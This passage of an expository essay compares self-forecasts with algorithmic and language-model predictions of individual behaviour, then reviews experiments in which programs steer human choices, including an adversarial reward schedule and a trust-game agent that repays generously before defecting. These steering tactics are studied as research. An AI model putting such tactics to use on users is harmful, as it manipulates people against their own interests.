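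The gap looks much larger when the forecasts are scored as probabilities. Calculated from the distribution of answers, the jobseekers' Brier score is about 0.32 (lower is better), which is worse than the 0.25 from giving everyone the same 53% chance. Their score suffered mostly because they said 100% when two in three was nearer the truth. A straight-line correction for this overconfidence improves their score to 0.23, close to the random forest's 0.22 with the same kind of correction, so their answers did contain useful information about their prospects.

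The jobseekers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the random forest's, or more accurate, among women, younger workers and people with a more academic education. The random forest had its largest advantage among men, older workers and people with vocational training.

Finding a job is only partly a choice, because employers also have to make an offer. An algorithm that forecasts continued unemployment may be predicting what local firms will do. The official data also count people who became self-employed as not having found a job, so a jobseeker who opened a shop as planned could be recorded as having made a wrong forecast. The 1.7 points are therefore weak evidence about how well an algorithm can predict people's decisions.

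### Gyms, phones and payday loans

Studies of consumers mostly report the average forecast and the average outcome, which is not enough to calculate an edge. Suppose half of a group say they will certainly take out another loan and the other half say they certainly won't, and then everyone does the opposite. The average forecast is exactly right, although every person was wrong. These studies can still show whether a crude rule would predict the average outcome more accurately than people's own forecasts do.

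In the best-known case, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier analysed the attendance of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. They also surveyed 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall about how often they expected to go in the next month. Those surveyed expected 9.50 visits on average, while average attendance at the clubs was 4.17. The forecasts and the attendance figures come from different people, so they can't be used to compute an edge.

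Predicting the same number of visits as last month would very probably have been more accurate than the forecasts of the people in the mall. Club members on monthly contracts averaged 5.5 visits in their second month of membership, 5.0 in the third and 4.6 in the fourth, so repeating last month's figure would have been too high by about half a visit on average. If the people in the mall went as often as the club members did, their forecasts were too high by more than five visits.

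Mistakes of this size can be expensive. Members who paid the full monthly fee of over $70 spent more than $17 per visit in their first six months, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10. Those who started on a monthly contract lost about $600 each over their membership.

People are much better at forecasting their phone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their screen time with an app. Every three weeks, participants forecast how much they would use Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The control group, which used their phones as usual, spent nearly two and a half hours a day on these apps and underestimated their future use by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%.

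The researchers had reminded participants of their recent use before asking for a forecast, and use was fairly steady. So predicting the same use as in the last three weeks would have removed much of the average error, but that error was already small. The average doesn't show how far off individual participants were, so the edge is again unknown.

The participants also predicted their own responses well. The researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during that period and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately.

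People could forecast their use accurately and still be unhappy with it. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time spent on these apps, and they restate their findings in a policy brief for Brookings (2026). When the app let participants set their own daily limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants knew enough about their weakness to guard against it once they had the means.

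Payday loans are a harder test, because repeat borrowing is expensive and critics say borrowers don't expect it. A typical loan costs $15 in interest per $100 for two weeks. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020), Allcott, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,205 customers of a large lender in Indiana as they took out a loan. On average, customers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70%, and 74% of the control group did so.

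A panel of 103 experts had expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points, but the actual gap was 4 points. Customers who had taken out no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance by 20 points, while more experienced customers were right on average. Predicting that everyone would borrow again would have been right for 74% of the control group, but the average forecasts don't show how many borrowers would have predicted better than that. If a lender has a large edge, it is most likely to be over new customers.

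These results also provide estimates for the credit model from the previous section, where β measures self-control and β̂ is what the borrower believes it to be. The researchers estimate that the average payday borrower has a β between 0.74 and 0.83 and a β̂ between 0.76 and 0.87. The average borrower therefore overestimates β by a few hundredths, not much more than the borrower who believed it was 0.51 when it was 0.50.

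In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a mistake that small could hurt the borrower as much as complete naivety. Unlike the basic credit model, the payday study's model lets the cost of repaying vary unpredictably over time, as when a car breaks down. The sudden jump then disappears, and small mistakes cause small losses. With a standard $500 cap on loans, simulated borrowers with the estimated self-control problems and mistakes get 89% to 96% of the benefit that a borrower with no self-control problem would get. The simulations take ordinary payday loans as given, so they don't show what a lender could do with a contract designed around the mistake.

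Payday borrowers predicted their own responses less accurately than the phone users did. Some were offered $100 to stay free of payday debt for eight weeks, and borrowers overestimated how much this offer would reduce their borrowing. A person can therefore be nearly right about what they will do without an offer and still misjudge how an offer will change it.

### Where the person knows more

In some tests, people know more about their own choices than outsiders who saw the same choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked online participants to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. The options differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute, and the researchers compared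 these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

The correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 would be a perfect match, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

The researchers also showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers who shared a participant's background did no better than the others. The participants seem to have known something about how they chose that another person did not learn even from a complete list of their choices.

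Morris and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had just made, after telling them to pay attention to how they were making them. Explaining such a choice is easier than forecasting a gym visit next month. The study also can't show whether an algorithm has an edge, because it treats the estimated weights as the correct answers. It does suggest that people's errors about the future don't come from a general inability to recognize what they want. A person may know exactly how much they value fitness and still wrongly predict whether they will go to the gym on Thursday evening.

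*Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?* compared how well stated and *implicit* attitudes predicted votes in real elections. Implicit attitudes are ones that people don't state outright and may not be aware of. Stated attitudes predicted votes better, even among undecided voters, whose choices some psychologists had hoped to predict with tests of implicit attitudes. An outsider who claims to detect what people secretly want may predict their choices less accurately than one who asks them.

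### Why people misjudge what they will do

The Wisconsin survey gives little support to the idea that bad memory explains poor self-forecasts. Interviewers asked a random half of the respondents whether they had voted in a recent state election before asking whether they would vote in the next one. The other half got the questions in the opposite order. About 80% of respondents remembered correctly whether they had voted, but thinking about it first made no difference to their forecasts, which were right about 80% of the time in both groups.

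People can know their own record and still give it too little weight. Rogers and Aida connect this with research on the "inside" view, in which people forecast from their present plans and circumstances and dismiss past experience because this time seems different. For example, a jobseeker with a promising interview coming up may feel certain of finding work, although the last four promising interviews did not lead to a job.

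Self-control problems make people's present intentions a worse guide to what they will do. A gym member who, like the borrower in the credit model, underestimates the temptation to put things off will forecast too many visits. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanations for their results include overconfidence about future self-control and about how efficiently people will manage tasks that take effort, such as exercise.

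People also fail to foresee how others will influence them. Someone uninterested in an election in September may vote in November because friends are going or a campaigner knocks on the door. Rogers and Aida note that self-declared non-voters were most likely to vote in the 2008 presidential election, which attracted by far the most attention. But if people were failing to anticipate the excitement, their forecasts should have improved as the election approached, and they did not improve over the five months of interviews in 2008.

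Practice with clear feedback probably improves self-forecasts. The payday study suggests this as a reason borrowers forecast better than gym members. Taking out another loan is costly and people notice it, while a skipped gym visit is easier to forget. Frequent borrowers have also been through the experience many times. This explanation fits the gap between new and experienced borrowers, but the study did not follow the same people as they gained experience. Borrowers who misjudged themselves badly at first may also have stopped using payday loans.

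Finally, some recorded errors are misreports rather than mistaken beliefs. People may say they will vote to sound like good citizens, or say they won't because they are fed up with politics. Asking for a forecast may also change the behaviour. *Walking the walk?*, a study of pledges to vote among young people, describes theories that predicting you will vote makes you more likely to do it, though recent evidence is mixed. If the effect is real, forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, and an outside predictor would have a larger edge over people who had not been asked for one.

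### Using both sources

Records and self-forecasts contain different information, which the Wisconsin results show clearly. The table gives the share of people in each group who voted.

| Votes in the last two comparable elections | Said they would definitely vote | Said they would not vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 16.0% |
| One | 79.7% | 45.5% |
| Two | 91.6% | 81.8% |

Among people with no recent votes, those who said they would definitely vote were more than three times as likely to vote as those who said they wouldn't. Someone with only the public record would treat both groups alike. But among people who said they would definitely vote, turnout was 35 points higher for those who had voted twice than for those who hadn't voted at all. An interviewer who relied on their answers would miss this difference.

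Predicting the more common outcome in each of the six groups would have been right 83.1% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the self-forecasts alone and 81.5% for the voting-record rule. In New Jersey, the same method barely beat the rule, 64.0% to 63.9%. Combining sources improves a yes-or-no forecast only if it changes some of the answers, and in New Jersey it rarely changed them.

The German study found a similar pattern. The random forest's yes-or-no forecasts explained 8.4% of the variation in who found work. Adding the jobseekers' own forecasts raised this to 13.0%, and adding the caseworkers' judgements raised it to 14.0%. The algorithm uses the histories of thousands of other people, which no jobseeker could know, but jobseekers know things that aren't in the agency's files, such as how hard they intend to look or whether a former colleague has promised to call.

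van den Berg and colleagues used these results to build the combined rule that was right 66.2% of the time. They had too few survey responses to test it on new people, so its advantage may be partly luck. They recommend that employment agencies routinely ask for self-forecasts, preferably through someone other than the caseworker, so that clients have less reason to give the answer they think the agency wants.

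An outside predictor who asks people about their plans can therefore have a larger edge than one who only keeps records. In Wisconsin, adding people's answers to their voting records raises the edge from 0.1 to 1.7 points. In the German study, adding the jobseekers' forecasts to the algorithm raises it from 1.7 to 3.2 points. A gym could do the same by asking new members on its sign-up form how often they expect to come. It could compare earlier members' answers with their attendance to learn how much to discount an answer like "three times a week".

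## How well language models predict individual people

A language model can base its predictions on almost anything a person has said or written, such as an interview, a diary or survey answers, whereas the voting and job-search algorithms used a few columns of official records. Researchers usually test these predictions by telling a model to answer questions as a particular person would, then comparing its answers with that person's own.

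Some of a model's success comes from knowing what most people would choose. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

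A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without knowing anything about them as individuals. If 70 in 100 people prefer life A, a model that always picks A agrees with 70% of them, while two people drawn at random agree only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Only accuracy above the 70% base rate is evidence that a model can predict individuals.

### Simulating a thousand interviewed people

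*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to predict individual people's answers with a language model. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave a language model the full transcript of one person's interview and told it to answer questions as that person. These included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, behaviour and circumstances. Participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

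The model's answers matched the participants' answers 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time when retested. Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy for each person by that person's retest consistency to get a *normalised accuracy*, which averaged 0.85.

They later repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it each person's answers to other survey questions as well as the interview. The model was right 72.8% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when retested, so the model's normalised accuracy was about 0.92. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time. The model therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, which is a strong result for predicting individuals' opinions.

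### Why a high normalised score is not an edge

Suppose someone answers 100 survey questions and repeats 80 of the answers two weeks later. A model that matches 72 of their answers has a normalised accuracy of 72/80 = 0.90. But on the first day, the person's best prediction of their later answers would probably have been the answers they had just given, and 80 of those would have been right. The model's predictive edge over the person's own prediction would be about minus 8 points.

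Even a normalised accuracy above 1 doesn't guarantee an edge. For the person in the earlier example who slips one time in ten, a model that predicts from their settled preferences is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 90/82 = 1.10. But the person knows these preferences too, so if they forecast carefully they would be right just as often, and the model's edge would be zero.

Dividing accuracy by consistency also inflates a model's score when people change their answers. A model that is right 60% of the time about someone who repeats 60% of their answers scores 1.0. If it is right 80% of the time about someone who repeats 95%, it scores 0.84, although it predicts the more consistent person much better.

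A high score is also easier to reach than it looks. In the newer results from Park and colleagues, predicting that everyone will give the most common answer to each question would give a normalised accuracy of about 0.75.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that imitates a particular person using detailed data about them, often their answers to earlier surveys. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building such twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and reactions to classic psychology experiments. Each person spent about two and a half hours answering.

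The twins were 71.7% accurate at predicting answers that the researchers had held back, compared with 81.7% for participants answering the same questions again and 59.2% for random guessing. Random guessing scores this high because near misses earn partial credit. For example, if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. Dividing by the participants' 81.7% gives a normalised accuracy of 0.88 for the twins and 0.72 for random guessing.

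The only thing participants in this study predicted about themselves was their score on a set of ability tests. They overestimated it by about 12 questions out of 42 on average, and an outside predictor could probably have been more accurate. They did not predict any of the choices that the twins had to predict.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with many of the same participants. It consisted of 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They compared full twins, which were given a person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, with models given much less information about the person.

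| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.2 points over demographic facts such as age, income and political party, a difference that chance could explain. They improved the correlation more clearly. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by 1, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

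Ranking people correctly helps a seller who wants to sort customers, like the bank that charged more for overdrafts where it expected more naive customers. But a correlation of 0.20 is a weak basis for sorting. If answers follow a normal distribution, a person whose twin ranks in the upper half of the twins has about a 56% chance of being in the upper half of people, compared with 55% using demographic facts alone and 50% by chance.

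Part of the reason is that people's answers are noisy, as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out in a re-analysis of the *Twin-2K-500* twins. If people's answers to a question correlate at only 0.5 with their own answers on a retest, even a perfect model of their stable views would reach a correlation of about 0.71, which is still far above 0.20.

Peng and colleagues got their main results from GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. The best correlation from any version was 0.23. The twins were also too similar to one another. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they were imitating.

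Park and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 5.5. When it had a person's interviews and survey answers, its simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal data 64% of the time. When it had only demographic facts, its simulations agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the no-data simulation 75% of the time.

The better model may explain some of this difference, but the questions probably matter too. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews explicitly contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, so there were fewer answers to look up.

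### Choices are harder than opinions

Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Predictions that everyone would make the group's average choice were off by 0.28. Simulations given both a two-hour interview and answers to a long survey were off by 0.29, so they were no more accurate than the group average.

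*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found the same for moral dilemmas. In the study, 46 adults completed a one-hour written interview with an AI and then chose what to do in 25 everyday situations where values conflict. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers using the full interview and 39.2% using no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. The sample is small, but the results rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points from the interview.

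Su and colleagues then used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the transcripts for evidence that GPT-5 had missed. For 85% of the errors, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types. Someone may come across as loyal and honest in an interview without revealing whether they would lie to protect a friend.

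Models also tend to predict more sensible choices than people make. Toubia and colleagues described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their digital twins did. In another task, the twins always chose the best strategy, but only about 30% of participants did. Park and colleagues tested eight such distortions with Claude Opus 5.5, and richer personal data reduced all of them except excessive rationality.

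This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to exploit people's mistakes. The lender in the credit model profits by predicting that a borrower will delay repayment even though delaying is expensive. A language model that predicted the borrower would choose the cheaper plan would be wrong in the same way the borrower is.

### Models trained on people's choices

Extra training on human data may correct such errors. Centaur, a language model first released in 2024, was trained on experiments in which people made repeated choices. The data cover 10 million choices by 60,000 people, according to The Debrief's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. But they don't link one person's choices across experiments, so Centaur could not learn how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. When Peng and colleagues tried building their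 twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1.

Its successor, *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026), fills this gap. The researchers collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people who each did several of 12 tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from a description of that task and the person's choices in another. For example, the model might use someone's choices between gambles to predict how much they share with others.

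The table shows the typical probability, calculated from the published scores, that each model gave to the choices people made. In each row, the information about each person came from a different category of task. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model without extra training on human choices.

| Task to predict | Cross-Centaur | Centaur | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 46% | 44% | 41% |
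| Weighing risk or delay | 49% | 45% | 48% |
| Learning categories and quantities | 45% | 42% | 44% |
| Sharing and cooperating | 31% | 30% | 31% |

Cross-Centaur's lead over the better alternative is at most about 2 percentage points in these four rows. It is still evidence that personal traits carry over, because Asano and colleagues found that the gains depended on giving the model the right person's earlier choices. But when predicting each choice, the models could also use the person's previous choices in the same task, an advantage that a self-forecast made before the task starts would not have.

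In November, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained a model called Chiron on questionnaire answers, personal writing and published experiments. Chiron is given part of a person's record and predicts withheld answers, most of them to questionnaires. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly.

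Chiron was right 52.2% of the time about people it had not seen before, across 25 types of data covered in its training. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models scored between 38.9% and 42.5%. On four questionnaires left out of its prediction training, Chiron scored 39.1% and the others scored between 31.2% and 37.0%, so its lead over the next-best model shrank from 9.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

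Some of the larger lead may come from learning which answers are common on each questionnaire, which requires no insight into individuals. But Chiron's predictions also depend on personal details. When Ye and colleagues edited a person's notes to describe more organised habits, Chiron's prediction of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records rose from 2.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

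### The missing comparison

None of these results compares a model's predictions with people's own forecasts of the same choices. Park and colleagues and Toubia and colleagues measured how consistently people gave the same answers when retested. Peng and colleagues compared twins with less informed models, and Su and colleagues used the most common answer and a model without personal data as baselines. Cross-Centaur and Chiron were compared with other language models. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 that scored a language model against self-forecasts found none. The published accuracy figures therefore don't show how large an edge a language model has over people's own forecasts, if it has one.

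How consistently people repeat their survey answers gives a rough estimate of the edge. If people predict that they will give the same answers again, the edge is about minus 7 points for Claude Opus 5.5 in the newer test by Park and colleagues and minus 10 points for the digital twins of Toubia and colleagues. I expect people to keep predicting their own opinions better than models do, since predicting an opinion mostly means stating it.

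The edge could easily be positive for behaviour that people misjudge, such as voting or going to the gym, but outsiders don't automatically predict it better. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 online betting markets about whether people would achieve their own goals. They succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, yet their own trades supplied 38% of the price movement towards the right answer. In markets about outside events, the market creator's trades supplied only 9%.

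### Predicting average responses

Researchers have also tested whether models can predict experimental results, which is closer to response prediction. Park and colleagues ran the same five experiments on participants and their simulations. The simulations given interviews and survey answers were good at predicting which effects would be larger, but they overestimated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

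Chiron predicted the size of effects more accurately. Across 15 studies left out of its training, its average error in effect size was 0.22 standard deviations, while the average errors of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranged from 1.25 to 3.90. It predicted the direction of an effect correctly 90.5% of the time.

These are predictions of average effects. They could help a gym owner choose between two text messages without running a trial, but they would not identify the 12 members in 100 who will come only if they get a text. To test whether a model can identify those members, researchers would have to run a randomised experiment and check whether the people predicted to respond most do respond more than others.

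### What months of conversation could add

An AI assistant that remembers past conversations may have more information about a user than a two-hour interview can reveal, and more information of the right kind improves predictions. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) tested how well a model could predict the survey answers of particular finance chiefs. The model's predictions improved steadily as it received more of a person's past answers, which were more useful than any other information it had about them.

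Additional conversation improves predictions less when it repeats information the model already has. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy in predicting answers to the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Months of chat about recipes and spreadsheets might add little to what an assistant learned about a user's politics in the first week.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested more directly how well conversation history predicts a person's values. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, exchanging an average of about 159 messages each. A model then used the chats to predict their answers to a questionnaire about values. Its predictions agreed moderately with their answers, but it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that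 AI can understand human values. An assistant may therefore gain a user's trust before it can predict them accurately.

Evidence on personality and mental health is mixed. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models rated people's symptoms from short spoken diaries. The ratings correlated with people's own reports at 0.42 on average, about the same as ratings by close friends, family and clinicians in earlier research. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that models matched or beat people's closest contacts at predicting personality, daily emotions and key behaviours. But when GPT-5 mini inferred the personalities of 518 people in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, most correlations between its inferences and their actual scores were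 close to zero.

An assistant's biggest advantage may be that it hears about both plans and outcomes. Suppose a user says on Sunday that they will finish their tax return by Wednesday, then asks on Thursday for help requesting an extension. After several such episodes, the assistant could learn how much to discount the user's deadlines. However, it mostly learns about the outcomes that users choose to mention, and a user who gives up on a plan may never bring it up again.

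## Laboratory experiments in steering choices

A program can predict a choice without influencing it. For example, an assistant that has learned that a user often misses deadlines can predict a late tax return without delaying it. To find out whether predictions can be used to change choices, researchers have built simple tasks in which a program controls the rewards, the order of events or the information people see.

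### Machines that matched pennies

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues. Each machine won a play if its choice of heads or tails matched the person's. Hagelbarger gave a commercial motive in his abstract for *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*: a computer that adapts could help telephone companies meet their customers' changing needs.

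*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains that both machines relied on very small records. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether it had changed its choice between them. For each situation, it kept a running count of whether repeating or changing its last choice would have won. It followed the count if it had won the last two times it was in that situation, usually followed it if it had won one of the two, and played at random if it had lost both.

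Shannon's machine used the same eight situations, seen from the opponent's side, and remembered only what the person had done the last two times in each. If the person had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won about 55 to 45 with roughly half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as memory.

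*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. By the formula for this game, that is an average gain of about 0.065 units per play. Luck would almost never produce even this small lead over so many plays. Tian and colleagues also built a modern program that beat 27 of 30 volunteers at the game.

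Hagelbarger's machine, like the predictor in the earlier matching-pennies example, could win without predicting people's choices better than they could themselves, and it won without steering anyone.

### A program that learned to steer

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave a program control of the rewards. In their main experiment, people repeatedly clicked on one of two squares and saw a smiley face if the click had earned them a cent or a sad face if it hadn't. Before each click, the program set whether each square would pay. It was designed to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. But it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it couldn't always pay for the target and never for the other.

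People saw only the result for the square they clicked. If they missed a reward on the other square, they never found out.

The researchers built the program in two stages. They first trained a small neural network on the records of 484 people who had played the game with ordinary reward schedules. The network used a person's clicks and rewards so far to estimate the probability of each possible next click. They then left the network unchanged and used it as a stand-in for a human player.

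In the second stage, another program played against the network over and over, earning a point each time the network chose the target. The program learned by trial and error where to place the rewards. Training it on real people would have taken far too many games.

Dezfouli and colleagues then tested the program on 157 new people. The network summarized each person's clicks so far, and the program used that summary to place the next rewards. People chose the target 70% of the time. The expected share with equal rewards on both sides and no steering is 50%, so steering raised it by 20 percentage points.

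The program had done better against the network, which chose the target 76.4% of the time, so about three-quarters of the simulated effect carried over to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the training data. The network had also learned from ordinary schedules, not the unusual ones the program gave people.

The program put the target's rewards where people would find them and the other square's rewards where they wouldn't. It often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once a person was clicking the target regularly, the program placed rewards on the other square, where the person didn't see them. It then needed only occasional rewards on the target to keep the person clicking it.

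Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The program learned to place a reward on the other square just after they had left it. This tactic requires predicting the next click, and the prediction is useful only because the program also controls the rewards.

### How wrong the model can be

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested what happens when the program has the wrong model of its player. They trained one version against *Q-learning*, a standard formula in which a player estimates each option's average reward from experience and usually picks the better one. This version got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the rate fell to 58.1% against the network that imitated people. The version trained against that network got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

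A model of the wrong kind of player still produced a steering effect of 5 to 8 points, compared with more than 20 for the right model. These are simulations, but they suggest that steering weakens gradually as the model gets worse and doesn't suddenly fail below some level of accuracy.

In another experiment, each person saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but hold back for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The program could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about the person, not even their responses. The researchers trained the network on data from 770 people and tested the program on 139 others.

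Participants made 11.7 errors on average when the program placed the rare shapes, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The program put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the training data made more errors, but not so close together that people would become alert again. These errors are slips rather than considered choices, but the program caused about 23% more of them using only what it had learned about people in general.

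The last experiment was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to a partner played by the program. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the program chose how much to return. One version of the program was designed to maximize its own earnings, and another was designed to leave both players with equal earnings.

The selfish version repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to send more. It then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The fair version used the same model of human players to narrow the gap in earnings.

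### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dezfouli and colleagues took the game with two squares from a public competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had invited researchers to design reward schedules for the game, to test whether mathematical models of learning can steer people better than psychological rules of thumb can. Each player would make 100 choices, with 25 rewards on each side.

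The competition had two tracks. In the static track, designers fixed the whole schedule in advance, and every player assigned to it got the same one. In the dynamic track, a program could place each reward in response to the player's earlier choices. The organisers planned to judge the tracks separately.

Their simulations had shown why the choice of model might matter. A fixed schedule designed for Q-learners got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 64% of the time. A simple rule that put the target's rewards first and the other side's rewards last reached 55%. A schedule designed for CATIE, a different model of learning, reached only 53%, so in this case a precise but wrong model did worse than the simple rule. Adaptive schedules reached 70% with the right model and 52% with the wrong one.

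The competition led to two papers in 2025 that seem to contradict each other. AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the organisers' paper, reports that the most effective schedule was based on CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), a model that combines several habits, such as repeating one's last choice and following recent trends. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition. The organisers conclude that mathematical models can steer people more effectively than psychological insight.

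Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that a hand-designed rule called RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick") beat every other entry. The rule is based on the idea that people like patterns and will stay with an option that seems to follow one.

At the start of the game, RaCaS rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the interval again towards the end. If a player tried the other side, the pattern paused until the player had committed to the target again. RaCaS placed most of the other side's rewards on rounds when a player was about to collect one from the target, or saved them for the last rounds.

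Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS got players to choose the target 70.4% and 69.2% of the time, or 69.8% overall. The competition tested 3,521 people, of whom 262 played against RaCaS.

### Why the two papers disagree

According to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the organisers' earlier preprint describes the static track, while RaCaS won in the dynamic one. Unlike the CATIE schedule, RaCaS could react to each player, so its higher score doesn't show that a psychological idea is better than a mathematical model.

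Comparing entries within each track is fairer. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the rule's designers, reports that the team also entered a fixed schedule based on intuition. That schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the static track winner's result. The organisers' claim that CATIE beat intuition may still be right about the intuitive schedules as a group.

Dezfouli and colleagues provide the missing adaptive program based on a mathematical model. They tested it outside the competition, but under the same rules and with players also recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The table shows how often people chose the target. The figure for CATIE is estimated from the reported gaps between RaCaS and the best fixed schedule.

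| | Designed with a mathematical model | Designed from a psychological idea |
|---|---|---|
| Same schedule for everyone | About 65% (CATIE) | About 64% |
| Adapts to each player | 70% (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 69.8% (RaCaS) |

The method of design made almost no difference in either row. A fixed schedule, which uses no information about the individual, produced a steering effect of about 15 percentage points, roughly three-quarters of the best result. Adapting to the player added 5 or 6 points. The adaptive programs also differed from the fixed schedules in other ways, so this gain is only a rough estimate of the effect of knowing the player's past choices.

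The competition also suggests that a model's value depends on how well it describes real people. The CATIE schedule barely worked on simulated Q-learners, but it beat the Q-learning schedules when the players were human.

Players facing RaCaS collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by clicking at random, while players facing the other schedules averaged about 29. Under RaCaS, players who divided their clicks more evenly collected more. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time averaged 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else.

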